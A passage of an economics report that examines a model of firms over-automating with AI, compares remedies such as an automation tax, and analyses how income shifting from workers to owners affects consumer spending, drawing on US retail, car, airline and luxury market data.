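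| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 cents | 63.3 cents |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 cents | 54.5 cents |
| 50 | 69.3% | 0.2 cents | 51.5 cents |

Most of the increase comes with the first few rivals. With fifty firms, competition has used up nearly all the profit from AI.

HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* reports that a monopolist bears the whole loss in spending and so automates at close to the efficient rate. That would be a poor reason to favor monopolies, although the podcast London Futurists took it to suggest that "monopoly-ridden economies" might be better at holding automation back. The model fixes output, so a monopolist in it cannot produce less to raise prices, which is the usual harm of monopoly. A monopolist also counts only the spending lost in its own sector. Ford was close to a monopolist in cheap cars, and nearly all of his workers' spending still went elsewhere. Falk and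 Tsoukalas say that a one-sector model understates the problem for this reason.

Better AI widens the gap because a firm can take customers from its rivals by automating if AI also produces more per task. When all firms do so, none gains market share, but each has automated further.

Falling wages can slow automation, since firms save less by replacing cheaper workers, but they may not raise workers' total income. The paper tests this by letting the wage fall by half a cent for each percentage point of automation. The seven firms then automate 44% of tasks instead of 65%, still above the joint optimum of 26%. More people keep their jobs, but the wage drops to 78 cents, and workers' total income comes to about 54 cents per task, slightly less than with fixed wages.

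### Which policies change a firm's decision

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by whether each changes what a firm gains or loses from automating one more task. The table applies their formulas to the main example.

| Policy | Share automated | Jointly best share | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
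| Workers receive half of profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of pay, not 30% | 67.1% | 50% | 17.1 |
| Four of the seven firms agree to act together | 50% at those four | 35% | 15 |
| Automation tax of 30 cents per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income raises living standards, but it gives a firm no reason to automate less. It goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises sales by the same amount whether or not a particular firm automates. If higher sales attract new firms into the market, the gap can even widen. A tax on profits also gives a firm no reason to automate less, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still makes the choice with the largest profit before tax.

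Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap by making each layoff less damaging, even though firms automate slightly more. An agreement among some firms also helps, but each member would gain by breaking it.

An automation tax charges each firm for the loss its automation imposes on the others. In the example, that loss is six-sevenths of 35 cents, or 30 cents per task. A tax equal to the harm done to others is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. At the jointly best rate, each firm would pay 10.5 cents per task on average. Unless the government returned the money, this would leave firms worse off than in the trap, so they would have good reason to oppose the tax. Money returned to firms could not also go to displaced workers. The government would also have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad.

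The paper's abstract says that "only" such a tax can solve the problem. That is too strong even within the model, because the gap also closes if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. Another version of the abstract, quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, leaves out "only".

Unpopular Front accepts the diagnosis but considers a tax too mild a remedy. The essay compares the model to Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that undermine the system they depend on. It also draws on the economist James Crotty, who described firms making investments they doubt because they fear their rivals will act first. On this view, society should decide collectively how fast to automate and how much to build. The model partly supports this, because seven firms acting as one would choose the better rate, but it cannot show that a public planner would know that rate or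 choose it.

### What the model counts as a loss

In the baseline model, each firm produces the same quantity no matter how much it automates. When workers spend less, the price falls until everything sells. This matters for the claim that automation beyond the joint optimum is a pure loss, because Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding profits and workers' money income.

As automation rises from 35% to 65% in the main example, workers lose 21 cents per task and owners lose 4.5 cents, a total of 25.5 cents. But the product's price also falls by 10.5 cents, and the welfare measure excludes this saving to buyers. Including it reduces the loss to 15 cents, which is the extra cost of fitting AI into the firms. So the additional automation is still wasteful here, but the loss is considerably smaller than the measured 25.5 cents. The measure also excludes the income of the companies that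 supply the AI and any value that displaced workers place on their free time.

Cheaper goods don't fully compensate the workers for their lost wages, because the workers buy a smaller share of the same output and people with other sources of income buy more. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge part of this problem when they discuss more productive AI, noting that a measure based on money flows understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

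If firms can sell more by cutting prices, they may also keep more of their staff. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a job market in which AI systems apply for openings alongside people, and firms choose how many positions to keep. Cheaper AI makes firms expand, which also creates work for people. In the model, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers respond weakly to lower prices, and almost nothing when they respond strongly. Falk and Tsoukalas's baseline does not allow lower prices to limit job losses in this way. Albrecht used this argument against Citrini Research, but it holds only while customers have money to spend.

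### What happens if owners spend their profits

The baseline also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In an extension, Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend a fixed fraction of profits there. Each firm then behaves as if it had fewer rivals, because some of the money it costs other firms would have come back to it when those firms' owners spent their profits. The joint optimum stays at 35%.

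The effect is small unless owners spend most of what they receive. If they spend half of their profits in the sector, the seven firms automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. Owners then spend 35 cents of each 70-cent saving, the same amount that displaced workers stop spending. The remaining gap comes entirely from the friction cost, which reduces the profits owners can spend. In the model, that money leaves the sector, but in practice much of it would pay engineers and consultants, who also buy things.

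Actual owners probably spend less than half of their yearly profit. Bayraktar estimates that an extra dollar of AI earnings, once built into share prices, adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. That figure is per dollar of share value, so if investors pay $20 for each dollar of lasting annual profit, each dollar of profit adds about 32 cents of spending a year. Even if owners spent all 32 cents on the sector's products, the firms would still automate 63% of their tasks.

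### Whether firms could agree to keep their staff

The dilemma depends on automation being profitable for each firm regardless of what others do. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) finds that this may not be true when a human team is a fixed cost and firms pay for AI by use. Suppose a support team costs $100,000 a year and can handle any number of orders, while AI costs $1 per order. AI is then cheaper only if the firm gets fewer than 100,000 orders a year. If other firms keep their staff, customers have money to spend, orders stay above that level, and the firm saves money by keeping its team. If the others automate, orders fall below that level and AI becomes cheaper.

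Either outcome can then sustain itself. If firms promised to keep their staff, those promises could hold, because no firm would gain by breaking its own while the others kept theirs. *The Reverse Big Push* treats Falk and Tsoukalas's result as the case where lost demand is too small to change which option is cheaper. Falling AI prices make that case more likely. If AI cost 50 cents per order, the firm would need more than 200,000 orders to justify the team.

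### Signs of the trap

The trap requires only that displaced workers lose some of their income for good, not that wages fall close to zero, and it worsens as they lose more. Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap” That Harms Both Workers and Firms* describes it as conditional on layoffs outpacing the economy's ability to reabsorb workers. If displaced workers instead moved into better-paid jobs, the externality would be positive and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because studies of earlier layoffs found large, lasting earnings losses.

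They also propose a way to detect the trap. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be hard to explain without lost demand. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and back offices in finance. In late 2026, the United States as a whole had low unemployment and record profits, so it did not show this pattern.

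## How spending shifts between goods when income moves to owners

A washing-machine maker could lose most of its sales even if owners spend or invest everything they receive, so that total spending holds up. A hundred families on ordinary wages own about a hundred washing machines, while one owner with their combined income has a use for two or three. The rest of the owner's money goes to other firms, or into land and shares.

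### The order in which households buy

Households meet their wants in a rough order. Food and shelter come first and take up most of a very small income. With more money, a family buys a refrigerator, a phone and a car. These are *mass-market goods*, standardized products that firms make at scale and most households buy. Services such as restaurant meals, childcare and air travel then take a growing part of the budget. Only very rich households spend much on *exclusive goods*, which depend on something scarce, such as a tailor's time or a seafront plot. People save at every stage, but those near the top save the largest share of their income.

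Households follow this order only loosely, since a poor family may save for a wedding and a rich one may drive an old car, but it is visible in food budgets. The Bank of America Institute (2025) reported that in 2025 lower-income households moved more of their food spending to groceries, while households earning over $150,000 moved more of theirs to restaurants.

*The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) models the top of this order, mainly to study how inequality affects innovation. In the model, every household wants only a certain quantity of each mass-market good. Until it reaches that quantity, it puts 99.6% of its spending into mass-market goods and 0.4% into exclusive ones. After that, it spends every further dollar on exclusive goods, which it always wants more of.

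The mix therefore changes abruptly once a household has all the mass-market goods it wants. If that happens at $250,000 of spending a year, a household that spends $150,000 buys almost no exclusive goods. The share spent on exclusive goods is 30% for a household that spends $357,000, 75% for one that spends $1 million, and 97.5% for one that spends $10 million.

The 30% figure comes from Carvalho and colleagues' analysis of 2.1 billion transactions by about 604,000 US households between 2015 and 2019. The top 1% of households spent about $358,000 a year on average, 30% of it at luxury firms. For everyone else, the luxury share was less than 1%. But these results depend on how luxury firms are defined. Carvalho and colleagues include any firm that makes more than half of its recorded sales to the top 1% of households by spending. When they counted only the hundred companies on the consultancy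 Deloitte's list of leading luxury businesses, the share was about 0.15% for most households and only 1% at the very top.

Most of the 30% therefore goes to sellers that are not famous luxury brands, and some of them may not be exclusive. A small hardware store counts as exclusive if one rich customer accounts for most of its recorded sales. On the other hand, the top 1% in these data are only 6,045 households, probably including few billionaires, and billionaires may well spend more than 30% on exclusive goods.

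### An example with output held at 100

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and spend all of it, while owners receive 40, spend three-quarters of it and invest the rest. Workers put 1% of their spending into exclusive goods and owners put in 30%, roughly as in the transaction data. Workers' income then falls to 5 and owners' income rises to 95, while prices and habits stay the same.

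- Before: workers buy 59.4 of mass-market goods and owners buy 21, which makes 80.4. Exclusive goods take 9.6 and investment takes 10.
- After: workers buy about 5 of mass-market goods and owners buy 49.9, which makes 54.8 after rounding. Exclusive goods take 21.4 and investment takes 23.8.

Total spending is still 100, but mass-market firms have lost almost a third of their sales. Slightly more than half of the lost spending has moved to investment, and the rest to exclusive goods. Workers' share of mass-market purchases has also fallen, from 74% to 9%.

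This calculation assumes that owners more than double their purchases of ordinary goods when their incomes more than double. If they already bought all the ordinary goods they wanted, they would keep buying 21 no matter how rich they became. The last column of the table shows how much further mass-market sales would fall in that case.

| Workers' income | Mass-market sales | Workers' part of those sales | Mass-market sales if owners are satiated at 21 |
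|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80.4 | 74% | 80.4 |
| 50 | 75.8 | 65% | 70.5 |
| 20 | 61.8 | 32% | 40.8 |
| 5 | 54.8 | 9% | 26.0 |

The mass market starts to shrink as soon as income moves from workers to owners. A ten-point fall in workers' income cuts mass-market sales by 6%, or by 12% if owners already buy all the ordinary goods they want. Owners become the main customers for ordinary goods only after workers' income falls much further, to below about 35.

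Growth could make up the loss. If automation also doubled output to 200 and workers still received 5% of it, mass-market sales would be about 110, compared with 80 before the change. Output would have to grow by 47% just to keep sales at 80. If owners were satiated, however, doubling output would raise mass-market sales only from 26 to 31, still far below 80.

Satiation in turn depends on the number of owners. Fifty million shareholding families can use far more dishwashers than a thousand can. If fifty million families owned shares, most of them would also spend like ordinary households, so the 30% share for exclusive goods would be too high. With a 10% share and no satiation, mass-market sales would fall by a fifth instead of a third.

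### Where satiated owners put their money

In Carvalho and colleagues' model, exclusive goods are made with human labor alone, and sellers charge 1.52 times the cost of that labor. About two-thirds of the price of a hand-built boat therefore goes to the people who build it. The example above is inconsistent with this markup, because its exclusive sales of 21.4 would pay about 14 in wages, nearly three times the 5 that workers are supposed to earn in the whole economy.

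Wages can fall to 5% of income only if machines make most of the exclusive goods too, or if the buyers of those goods are paying mainly for a location or a brand. If rich people insist on human cooks, musicians and nurses, wages will stop falling well before they reach that level. That preference would also make an economy of wealthy owners and their staff more likely than one in which nobody works.

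Some things that rich people want cannot be produced in larger numbers. The economist Fred Hirsch called them *positional goods* in 1976, because their value depends on having what others do not. If a bay has room for only ten villas and the incomes of everyone who wants one double, the price may double too, but builders get no new orders. The seller of a villa then has the buyer's money and the same choice of what to do with it.

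The example holds output at 100 by assuming that owners' savings pay for new machines and buildings. If owners instead use their savings to buy villas, paintings and existing shares from one another, the economy faces the shortage of demand described by Imas and by Fornaro and Wolf.

### How concentrated spending already is

Owners in the example account for a third of consumer spending before wages collapse and 93% afterwards. Estimates of the top tenth's share of US consumer spending today range from 23% to 46%.

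The high figure comes from the research firm Moody's Analytics, which estimated in mid-2025 that the top tenth of households by income accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending. This became the widely repeated "nearly half". Moody's has since corrected how it accounts for taxes and now gives 45.8% for 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Moody's puts the top fifth's share at 59%, according to *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026).

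The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates are much lower. In its annual survey, the top tenth accounted for 22.9% of spending in 2024. Its experimental *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* adjusts the survey to match total consumption in the national accounts. In that series, the top 1% accounted for 7.1% of spending and the top 5% for 17% in 2015–19, and the top tenth accounted for 25.7% in 2023.

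Moody's estimates each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its disposable income, not by observing purchases. The saving estimates come from Federal Reserve data on wealth, and any error in them becomes an error in spending. If a group receives $100 and seems to have saved $10, the spending estimate is $90. If the group really saved $25, it spent only $75, and the estimate is a fifth too high.

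Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, considers the Moody's figure of 45.8% implausible. Most estimates put the top tenth's share of income after taxes and transfers between 30% and 37%, and people with high incomes save more than others, so their share of spending should be even lower. If the top tenth received 37% of income and households as a whole saved 4% of theirs, the top tenth would have to spend nearly a fifth more than its disposable income to account for 45.8% of spending. Some rich people do this by selling shares or borrowing against them, since disposable income excludes gains in share prices, but it is hard to believe that a whole tenth of the population does so every year.

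The Bureau's survey has the opposite weakness, because rich households are reluctant to answer it. Hoham and Yang report in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* that the top fifth receives 47% of all income in this survey, compared with 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better. People also forget or leave out much of their spending. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the two sources, it found that survey answers in 2022 accounted for only 37% of the national total for clothing and footwear and 31% for recreational goods. To fill these gaps in its experimental accounts, the Bureau scales up everyone's reported spending in a category by the same proportion, which is correct only if the rich leave out no larger a share of their spending than other people do.

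The accounts also include health care that employers and governments pay for, which is spread more evenly than what people buy themselves. A family on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, counts as consuming care that it did not pay for. Including this care makes sense in a measure of living standards, but it makes the accounts a poor guide to who has money to spend in shops. The Bureau ranks households by spending and Moody's ranks them by income, but that difference cannot explain the Bureau's lower figures, because ranking by spending normally gives the top group a larger share of spending.

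The Bureau considers the survey answers of the top 5% unreliable, so it replaces them with a Pareto distribution. It chose one in which the number of households spending above a given level falls by three-quarters each time that level doubles. This assumption alone gives the top 1% about 45% of the top 5%'s spending. The share in the published figures for 2015–19 is 42%, so the 7.1% for the top 1% rests largely on an assumption about people the survey hardly reaches.

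The sources also disagree about the trend. In the Bureau's accounts, the top tenth had 26.3% of spending in 2000, slightly more than in 2023. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, told Bloomberg that he would not insist on the 45% figure but would strongly defend the claim that the share has risen over three decades. Hoham and Yang, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used a tax-adjusted version of the Moody's method and found that the top fifth's share of consumption rose slightly, from an average of 53% in the 1990s to 57% from 2020 to mid-2025. Its share of wealth rose from 61% to 71%. Spending therefore became concentrated much more slowly than wealth, as one would expect if the rich saved much of what they gained.

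Hoham and Yang also simulated how this concentration changes the economy's response to economic shocks, comparing households as they were in 2022 with a less concentrated version based on 1998. In the more concentrated economy, total consumption fell less when the job market weakened and more in a year without investment returns, because more of the spending came from people who live partly off their assets. The differences were small, but they would presumably grow if capital income replaced most wages, since a fall in share prices would then reduce nearly all private spending power at once.

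### The dispute over the "K-shaped economy"

Since the pandemic, commentators have described the United States as a "K-shaped economy", in which the rich do better while the poor do worse, like the diverging arms of the letter. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, complains in NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?* (2026) that people now use the phrase for any increase in inequality, even when the poor are also gaining.

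At the start of 2026, payments data showed a K-shaped pattern, with spending growing faster among people with higher incomes. Card spending by Bank of America's higher-income customers was 2.5% higher in January than a year before, compared with 1% for middle-income customers and 0.3% for lower-income customers (Fortune, 2026). The Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026) still reported this pattern in May, but its August issue found that only the top 5% were still pulling ahead. Spending had grown by 5.4% among lower-income households and 4.9% among middle-income households in the year to July, and after-tax wages were growing faster for lower-income households than for higher-income ones.

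That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the K-shaped economy is over". PBS News' *Bessent said the K-shaped economy ‘is over.’ Here’s what financial experts say* (2026) noted that many Americans were still worried about affording things. Former labor secretary Robert Reich disagreed more bluntly in *An Open Letter to Scott Bessent* (2026). He conceded that real wages might be growing slightly faster at the bottom, but argued that the booming stock market was mostly benefiting people with high incomes.

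Bessent and Reich were largely talking about different things. Strain sees pay converging between workers with and without college degrees, which supports Bessent on wages. The economist Claudia Sahm points out that the top 1% own a third of wealth and the bottom half own less than 3%. Equal growth rates don't close that kind of gap. If a household that spends $40,000 a year and one that spends $200,000 both spend 5% more, the first adds $2,000 and the second $10,000.

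It is also uncertain how healthy the growth in lower earners' spending was. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reported economists' warnings that credit use might be making spending look healthier than it was. The Bank of America Institute found little sign of distress among the bank's customers, more of whom were paying off their cards in full each month. But higher prices also raise spending. Clay Ramsay, a researcher at the University of Maryland, said in Xinhua's *Affluent Americans drive retail growth amid high inflation* (2026) that lower earners were spending more dollars on the same things. In the same article, published in November, the economist Dean Baker said that real wages were falling and that wages were not driving consumption.

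Data covering several years are also inconclusive. Moody's estimates that spending by the top tenth grew by 62% between the third quarters of 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Horwich compares this with a panel of 200,000 households that the New York Fed uses, in which retail spending grew by 36% for the top third and 29% for the bottom third over roughly the same period. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, the top tenth spent less in 2024 than in 2023. The New York Fed's figures don't rule out a K-shaped divide confined to the richest few percent, which would be hard to see in data that sort households into thirds.

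The top 5% are also the most informative group for judging how a shift to capital income would affect spending. In July their spending grew faster than their after-tax wages for the second month in a row. The Bank of America Institute thinks the likely reason is the stock market, which had risen by nearly 20% in a year. Two months of card data are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that owners can keep spending when their pay growth slows. The rest of the dispute is about a few percentage points of growth in an economy where most households still live on wages.

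### How the spending of the rich changes everyone else's

Owners' spending may also change workers' habits. Robert Frank, Adam Seth Levine and Oege Dijk argue in *Expenditure Cascades* (2014) that people judge whether a house, a car or a wedding is good enough by looking at those just above them. When the richest families build bigger houses, the next richest find their own cramped and build bigger ones too. The pressure moves down the income scale until it reaches families whose pay has not risen. They call this process an *expenditure cascade*. In US census data, they found that places where inequality grew faster also had larger increases in bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes.

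Parents bid for houses in good school districts partly out of vanity, but also because a child's address determines which public school the child attends in most of the United States. Parents who refuse to bid may have to accept a worse school, even if they care nothing about status.

In *Trickle-Down Consumption* (2016), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse compared US states over time and found that middle-income households spent a larger share of their income where and when the rich had higher incomes. They estimate that these households would have saved between 2.6% and 3.2% more by the mid-2000s if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median. They concluded that neither expected raises, borrowing against more valuable houses nor higher local prices could fully explain the pattern. The effect was strongest for goods that other people can see and for goods that people buy more of as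 they get richer. A desire for status would explain the effect on visible goods, while the effect on the other group may arise because restaurants and shops that open to serve the rich also attract middle-income people nearby.

If income shifted mildly toward owners, a spending cascade would support total demand, because the middle class would save less while the rich saved more. This would leave the middle class with smaller savings and more debt, and Bertrand and Morse did find more bankruptcy filings where top incomes were higher. If labor income collapsed almost entirely, workers could not cut their saving, because in the example they already spend everything. They could keep up only by borrowing, and few lenders would want customers whose wages had fallen by more than 90%.

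Higher housing costs could still force workers to change what they buy. If owners' demand for land raised housing from 30% to 50% of workers' spending, workers with an income of 5 would have 2.5 left for everything else, instead of 3.5. This would happen mainly where owners and workers want the same land. In towns where owners don't want land, the collapse in wages would lower rents.

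## What retail and luxury markets show so far

Sellers have already had to adapt to widening income gaps. In the United States, hundreds of department stores have closed and thousands of dollar stores have opened, while airlines and carmakers have shifted toward their most expensive products. Worldwide, the richest customers buy a growing share of luxury goods. But total pay in the United States kept rising over this period, even though wages grew unevenly. Sellers' results can therefore show the direction firms take when their customers' incomes diverge, but not how far they would go if most wages were gone.

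### Department stores and dollar stores

Sears and Kmart had about 3,500 stores between them when they merged in 2005. Twenty years later only a handful remained. Macy's announced in 2024 that it would close about 150 department stores and keep about 350. It also planned to open new stores, mostly for its two upscale chains, Bloomingdale's (luxury clothes and accessories) and Bluemercury (beauty products).

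Dollar General grew while these chains shrank. It had fewer than 9,000 stores at the start of 2010 and now has more than 21,000, according to The New York Times' *Americans of all incomes head to dollar stores to stay frugal* (2026). In 2024 the company told investors that about 60% of its sales came from core customers, mostly households earning less than $35,000 a year. It plans about 4,725 new stores, remodels and relocations in its 2027 fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar General Raises Fiscal 2026 EPS Outlook After Third-Quarter Sales Rise 4.5%* (2026).

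The consultancy Deloitte described this split in *The Great Retail Bifurcation* (2018). Over five years, revenue had grown 81% at retailers with premium products, 37% at retailers that competed on price, and only 2% at those that tried to balance the two.

Recent results are less clear-cut. Retailers report *comparable sales*, which cover only stores that have been open for some time, so new openings don't inflate the growth rate. In the third quarter of 2026, comparable sales rose 4.6% at Dollar Tree, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dollar Tree Q3 2026* (2026), and 3.1% at Dollar General, according to PYMNTS's *Dollar General Sales Up 3.1% as Consumers Feel More Constrained* (2026). They rose 1% at the department store chain Dillard's, according to Howland's *Dillard's grabs some market share again despite weak sales growth* (2026). Overall, prices rose faster than that, so Dillard's may well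 have sold fewer goods.

But mid-priced Kohl's grew again in most categories, and its profits rose sharply. *Kohl's turns a corner in Q3, no thanks to Sephora* (Howland, 2026) credits the chain's own-brand goods and better stores. The results suggest that some of mid-priced retailers' trouble came from poor management, which a chain can fix, though one good quarter doesn't reverse a long decline.

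In December, Macy's raised its forecast for annual comparable sales growth to between 1.2% and 1.6%, because strong demand at its Bloomingdale's and Bluemercury chains was making up for weakness at Macy's-branded stores. Reuters' *Macy's raises annual comparable sales forecast as premium banners fuel holiday optimism* (2026) attributes the difference to higher-income customers, who kept spending despite inflation.

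Growth at dollar stores is an unreliable measure of poverty because better-off households have started shopping there too. Late in 2025, Dollar Tree reported that it had three million more customer households than a year earlier and that about 60% of them earned more than $100,000. A year later, its sales were still growing mainly because of extra visits rather than larger purchases, according to *Dollar Tree predicts holiday shoppers will 'buy closer to need'* (James, 2026).

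Selling to poor households can also go badly. Dollar Tree paid almost $9 billion for Family Dollar in 2015. In 2024 it decided to close nearly 1,000 of the chain's stores, and in 2025 it sold the rest for about $1 billion. Family Dollar's customers had lower incomes than Dollar Tree's, and inflation had left them with less to spend on things other than food. If wages fell sharply, a discounter might gain customers from more expensive shops while its original customers bought less, so its total sales could rise or fall.

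### Other reasons for the shrinking middle

Online shopping could have produced much of this pattern even if incomes had not diverged. Its share of US retail sales rose from less than 1% in 2000 to about 16% in 2025. Online competition hurts department stores much more than dollar stores because department stores sell clothes and kitchenware, which are easy to ship. Dollar stores sell cheap basics, and delivering a $2 bottle of detergent costs more than the seller earns on it.

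Debt explains many of the bankruptcies. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, and the company has to repay the loans. The investment firm Ares and Canada's national pension fund led such buyouts of 99 Cents Only, a discounter, in 2012 and Neiman Marcus, a luxury department store, in 2013. Neiman Marcus went bankrupt in 2020 and 99 Cents Only in 2024. Because 99 Cents Only sold to the poor and Neiman Marcus to the rich, a shortage of middle-income customers cannot be the common cause.

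The owner of Saks Fifth Avenue bought its luxury rival Neiman Marcus in December 2024, mostly with borrowed money, fell behind on payments to suppliers, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2026. Bloomingdale's, which has similar customers but not that debt, had record sales in 2026 (Howland 2026, *Saks who?*). It took some of those sales from Saks and Neiman Marcus, so its growth overstates how much more the rich were spending.

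A third possibility is that the middle shrank because households moved up. The Pew Research Center counts a household as middle-income if it has between two-thirds and twice the median income, adjusted for household size. Between 1971 and 2023, the share of American adults in such households fell from 61% to 51%, while the upper-income share rose by eight points and the lower-income share by three. Most of the net change was therefore upward. Such a shift would help premium stores and hurt mid-priced ones even if no one became poorer.

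The comparison between Macy's own chains separates these causes most clearly. Bloomingdale's and Macy's share an owner, its debts and its exposure to online shopping, so none of these easily explains why the upscale chain is growing faster. Higher spending by richer customers and the sales that Saks lost explain it more easily. Online shopping and debt explain the long decline of department stores at least as convincingly as inequality does.

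The comparison can't distinguish the effect of more inequality from the effect of more well-paid professionals. That difference would be crucial if labor income collapsed, since a store that grew because more lawyers and engineers could afford to shop there depends on wages as much as Kohl's does.

### Cars, airlines and theme parks

According to the research company Cox Automotive, US car dealers could order 36 models priced at $25,000 or less in December 2017, but five years later they could order only 10. Over the same period the number of models priced at $60,000 or more rose from 61 to 90. Inflation accounts for some of this, since $25,000 in 2017 bought as much as $30,000 in 2022. In September 2025 the average price of a new car passed $50,000 for the first time, and a few months later Nissan stopped making the Versa, then the cheapest new car in the country.

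The shift began partly because computer chips ran short in 2021. Carmakers put the chips they had into their most profitable vehicles and found that they could earn more from fewer cars. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because cheap models kept disappearing after it ended. Buyers' preference for large vehicles also worked against small cars, as did tariffs on imported cars in 2025.

Carmakers can sell mostly to well-off buyers and poorer households can still drive, because they buy those cars used. This depends on having many well-off buyers, since if a few rich households bought nearly all new cars, there would be too few used ones for everyone else.

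Delta Air Lines' premium seats brought in $15 billion in 2019, compared with $22 billion for the main cabin. By the last quarter of 2025, premium revenue had overtaken main cabin revenue, at $5.7 billion to $5.6 billion. Premium includes seats with a little more legroom as well as business class, so not all of these passengers are rich. Delta also now sells most of its domestic first-class seats, whereas it used to give most of them to frequent flyers as free upgrades.

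Disney has raised its top prices but still sells cheaper tickets. The cheapest one-day ticket to Disneyland in California was $104 in 2019 and still $104 in October 2025, though only on a few quiet days. The most expensive rose from $149 to $224. Disney also sells a pass for skipping lines that can cost more than $400 a day. In its 2025 fiscal year, attendance at its American parks fell by about 1% while spending per visitor grew by about 5%.

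An airline or a theme park pays most of its costs whether or not its seats or rides are filled, so it has a reason to keep selling cheap tickets for the space richer customers leave empty. A carmaker saves the cost of a small car by not building it, which gives it less reason to keep its cheapest models.

In all three industries, the richer buyers are mostly people with high salaries. Below the top 1%, even affluent American households get most of their income from work, and employers pay for many business-class seats. If wages collapsed for lawyers, managers and programmers too, these firms would lose many of the customers they have been pursuing. Owners of capital would remain, but there may be too few of them to fill every premium cabin.

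### Who buys luxury goods

Luxury brands are more used to depending on a small number of rich customers than most sellers are. The consultancy Bain & Company and Altagamma, an association of Italian luxury companies, estimate worldwide luxury spending in 2026 at €1,526 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lusso*. That includes cars, hotels, art and yachts. Personal luxury goods, such as handbags, clothes, jewelry and perfume, account for €367 billion, 2% more than in 2025. Growth had averaged 5% a year over the previous 15 years, according to Reuters' *Luxury goods sales seen returning to growth in 2026, but outlook fragile* (2026).

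Bain expects top luxury customers to spend about €780 billion in 2026, just over half of the total, and to buy 48% of personal luxury goods. The slides of the previous edition, D'Arpizio and Levato's *Bain-Altagamma Luxury Goods Worldwide Market Study* (2025), give earlier figures. Everyone else's purchases are total sales minus those to top customers.

| Year | Personal luxury sales (€ billion) | Buyers (millions) | Top customers' purchases (€ billion) | Everyone else's purchases (€ billion) |
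|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 284 | 380 | 88 | 196 |
| 2024 | 364 | 350 | 165 | 199 |
| 2025 | 358 | 330 | 165 | 193 |
| 2026 | 367 | 315 | 176 | 191 |

Top customers doubled their purchases in seven years and accounted for all of the market's growth. Everyone else spent slightly less in euros than in 2019 and, because prices had risen so much, bought far fewer goods. The number of buyers peaked at 400 million in 2022 and has since fallen by 85 million, to fewer than in 2013.

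In earlier editions Bain put the top customers at about 2% of all buyers. If that is still right, roughly 6 million people spend an average of €28,000 a year on personal luxury goods, and the other 309 million spend about €620 each.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also works with Altagamma, but it surveys customers and defines its top tier as those who spend more than €50,000 a year on luxury goods and experiences. They spend €420,000 on average. BCG's *Luxury is back on track, on healthier foundations* (2026) reports that this group's share of luxury spending rose from 14% in 2015 to 24% in 2025, as its purchases grew by 8% a year. These figures imply that everyone else's spending grew by only about 11% over the decade. Both consultancies sell advice to luxury brands. Their estimates of the top share differ by a factor of two because they define the group and the market differently, but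 both show the share rising.

Individual companies' results are consistent with this pattern. Sales at Hermès, which sells handbags for $10,000 and more, grew by 9% in 2025. Gucci, which had relied more on occasional buyers, saw its sales fall by about a fifth that year. Gucci had also changed its designer and style, so income differences explain only part of the gap.

### Why occasional buyers left

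Luxury brands drove away many of the 85 million customers they lost, so the loss is not simply a sign of a squeezed middle class. By 2025 the same well-known handbags cost 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as in 2019, according to D'Arpizio and Levato, while US consumer prices overall had risen by about a quarter. Brands also launched far fewer new signature bags. Even very rich clients felt "betrayed", Bain told Reuters in *Luxury sector to revive in 2026 but price hikes leave shoppers 'betrayed'* (2025).

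In BCG's survey, about 70% of luxury consumers had decided against a purchase in the past year because the price seemed unjustified. The share was similar among occasional buyers and top-tier customers. If falling incomes were the main problem, rich customers should have turned down purchases much less often. But the survey covers luxury consumers, so it probably misses many people who have stopped buying luxury goods altogether, and their reasons matter most here.

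Many of the lost customers still spend on luxury in other ways. The number of people who buy luxury, including travel and fine dining, is holding at around 450 million, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Sales of second-hand luxury grew by 7–8% a year between 2019 and 2025, three to four times as fast as sales of new goods. Someone who spends €600 on a hotel weekend or a used handbag instead of a new handbag has not necessarily become poorer.

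About half of the brands in accessible luxury, the cheapest luxury tier, probably grew in 2025, compared with 35% in the top tier and 25% in the middle, according to Bain & Company's *Finding a New Longevity for Luxury*. The middle did worst, as in department stores, but here the cheapest tier did better than the most expensive. In cars, hotels, wine and restaurants, however, the high end gained share, Bain & Company reported in November 2025.

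Regional sales figures also weaken the link to American inequality. Bain expects sales of personal luxury goods to grow by 7–9% in the Americas in 2026. Claudia D'Arpizio, the study's lead author, says that every group of customers in the United States is buying more, from accessible luxury to the top end. Mainland China's market is shrinking by 1–3%, and D'Arpizio points to a new tax on the richest Chinese consumers and to younger consumers who prefer local brands.

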